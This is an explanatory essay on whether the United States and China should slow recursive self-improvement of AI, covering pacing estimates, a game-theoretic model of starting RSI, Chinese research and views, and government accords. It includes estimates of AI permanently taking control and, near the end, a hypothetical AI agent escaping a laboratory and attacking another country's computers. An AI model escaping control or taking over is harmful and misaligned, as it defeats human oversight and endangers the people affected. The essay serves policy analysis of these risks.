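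The third objection is that the United States might not notice in time that China was pulling ahead. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but American officials would first have to recognise that it was. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its threshold for accelerating research almost four months before recognising it, and American officials would know much less about a Chinese company's unreleased models. The AI Futures Project's lower estimate of the entire American lead is four months. Speeding up would also take time if a company had dispersed its research teams or leased its chips to customers, so a prudent government would begin well before China drew level.

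### Years of slowdown, months of lead

The AI Futures Project favours pacing even if China doesn't join in, but thinks a national slowdown would leave far too much danger. In its August example, careful American regulation that still kept the country ahead of China cut the chance of AI permanently taking control from 75% to around 40%. The group calls these numbers illustrative and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard AI is to align.

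The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. American regulation alone could delay development by at most a year or so. An international agreement could delay it by years or possibly decades, so Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs one. It seems to Lifland that Amodei expects the risk to be very small with mostly domestic measures, though Amodei never quite says so.

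Parrack's analysis doesn't settle this disagreement. It shows that the United States could perhaps slow to roughly China's pace without losing its lead, but could not stay much slower than that for long. China's pace would also rise as AI took over more Chinese research. The US compute advantage may be enough to allow one extra year for safety, but China would have to slow down too if safety needed ten.

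Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Americans would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. In August the group also gave more hopeful reasons for starting with domestic rules. China might copy them because it also wants AI to be safe, and experience with them would make an agreement easier to run.

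Under an agreement, both countries could accumulate chips that they weren't using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could put all those chips into research at once, and the takeoff would be very fast. Gradual domestic limits pose less of this risk, partly because nobody expects them to last as long.

### Two states deciding whether to start

Conitzer uses game theory to ask when it makes sense to start RSI if somebody else faces the same choice. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each either start RSI or wait. A player gains a benefit of 1 from starting its own RSI and nothing from the other's. RSI also causes expected damage of r, which falls on both players equally, whoever starts it.

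The result depends on whether the second start adds to the danger. The risks might add up, so that two starts do twice the expected damage. Or both starts might share one risk, for instance because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. The table gives the payoff to player A.

| What happens | Payoff to A if the risks add up | Payoff to A if there is one shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
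| Only A starts | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Only B starts | −r | −r |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

If the risks add up, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r whatever B does, so A should start if r is below one and wait if r is above one. If there is one shared risk and B has started, A should start too, because starting brings the benefit and the damage is the same either way. Conitzer works out four of the six cases below, and the other two follow from the formulas.

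| Damage r | If the risks add up | If there is one shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and each gains 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both start, and each loses 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Both wait | Each waits if it expects the other to wait, and starts if it expects the other to start |

Only one of these cases, where the risks add up and r is between one half and one, is the prisoner's dilemma that Hammond sees in the AI race. When the risks add up and r is 3/2, a state hurts itself by starting, so a sensible state would wait even if its rival went ahead, as Irving argues for companies. Conitzer says most people at the FAR.AI event would have put r much higher still.

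With one shared risk and r at 3/2, both waiting and both starting are stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Conitzer prefers to imagine two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and a single lit candle would burn the house down if it is flammable. Neither would light one if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour is already burning candles, the other gains nothing by going without. Conitzer suspects that people would end up in this absurd position mostly out of habit. The neighbours are used to burning small candles without harm, so when the shop has only large ones left, each still expects the other to light them.

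In the shared-risk game, a state's choice depends on the chance q that its rival will start. At r = 3/2, starting costs 1/2 for certain, while waiting has an expected cost of 1.5q. Waiting is better only if q is below one third. The general condition is

q < 1 − 1/r.

If the damage were ten times the benefit, a state should wait unless it thought its rival at least 90% likely to start. A government that greatly fears RSI can therefore wait even if it distrusts its rival, but one that thinks the danger only slightly exceeds the benefit will start if it has even a modest suspicion that its rival will.

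Conitzer's payoffs leave out the main fear behind the rival-state argument, that of living under the power of whoever gets there first. Suppose a state that waits while its rival starts suffers an additional loss of d. If the risks add up, starting is then the best reply to a rival's start whenever r is below 1 + d. Without this loss, a state would wait at r = 3/2 whatever its rival did. If it feared domination as much as it valued the benefits (d = 1), it would wait only if it expected its rival to wait.

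The rival-state argument justifies starting if the danger is small, if a second state starting would add little to it, or if domination by the rival would be nearly as bad as the disaster itself. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement would probably kill everyone has no reason to worry about who starts it first. If each side would wait as long as the other did, a government can help most by giving its rival good evidence that it is waiting. Real research has no single start button, as Conitzer says, but states could create a clear decision by agreeing on a red line.

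### How Chinese researchers and officials see it

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap for self-improving AI called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), the roadmap has five levels. At level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed, and at level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At levels 3 and 4, AI takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release. At level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

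The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. About three quarters belonged to levels 1 and 2, and 29 (5.9%) to level 5. Those 29 papers are not evidence of full RSI, because nobody has yet shown gains that continue from one generation of models to the next. The researchers consider coding the clearest route to it because tests give immediate feedback. Even at level 5, people could still set the objectives, control access to resources and veto a release.

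Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they also hope recursive self-improvement will help with the rising cost of developing AI, a reason that should appeal most to companies with little compute. Other Chinese groups work on it too. TsinghuaC3I, a research centre at Tsinghua University, lists it among its areas, and New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve, a system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that repeatedly varies AI models, their training and their data. This work shows what researchers want to build, but not what the Chinese government would permit or accept in a treaty, so it doesn't prove the rival-state argument's claim that China won't hold back. American companies have announced the same ambition.

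Chinese analysts have their own reasons to distrust American calls for restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at its centre for AI governance, responds to the June report in which Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing down. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering three days before the report, at a valuation of $965 billion, and it released two new models five days after. The researchers note that the report's figures served as both a warning of danger and an advertisement to investors of the company's technical strength.

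They also doubt that Anthropic speaks for humanity. The company forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but they say its limits leave foreign intelligence work largely untouched. They cite a report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use a model and design offensive hacking operations. A Chinese official who read this would have reason to see a pause as a way of preserving an American lead.

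The Fudan researchers' practical objections resemble those made in the United States. Like Anthropic, they think AI training is easy to hide. They add that models may go through several generations before negotiators finish a treaty, and that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". They conclude that companies can't arrange a pause unless governments enforce it. China and the United States can therefore each point to the other's ambitions as a reason to continue.

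China's official position is less definite. According to The Rundown AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun rejected AI warnings aimed at China but called for cooperation on governing AI worldwide. His statement leaves open how much risk China would tolerate from RSI.

### What governments have done

Governments took three notable steps in September 2026, and none of them limits the automation of AI research.

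On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

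The proposed institution could one day oversee a limit on research, since it would have thresholds and a means of checking, but for now it is only an idea to explore. Testing before deployment may also come too late to affect internal use. Brakel welcomed the statement as the first in which heads of state recognised that companies can't manage the risks of AI alone, and responded by calling for binding oversight.

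On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the name Trump now prefers for AI in general. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The audits are to be independent, and the companies also agreed to guard against AI getting into systems it shouldn't. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but at the same event he backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). None of the reported terms would slow research, and more data centres would allow more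 of it.

The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier, at Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical except that the American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

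The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue with China would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But a week after the summit, The Star had run an article headlined *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

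The channel could still matter for automated research. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning might keep the second country from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But a sudden severalfold speedup in a company's AI research would not be an incident, and neither government has said it would tell the other about one.
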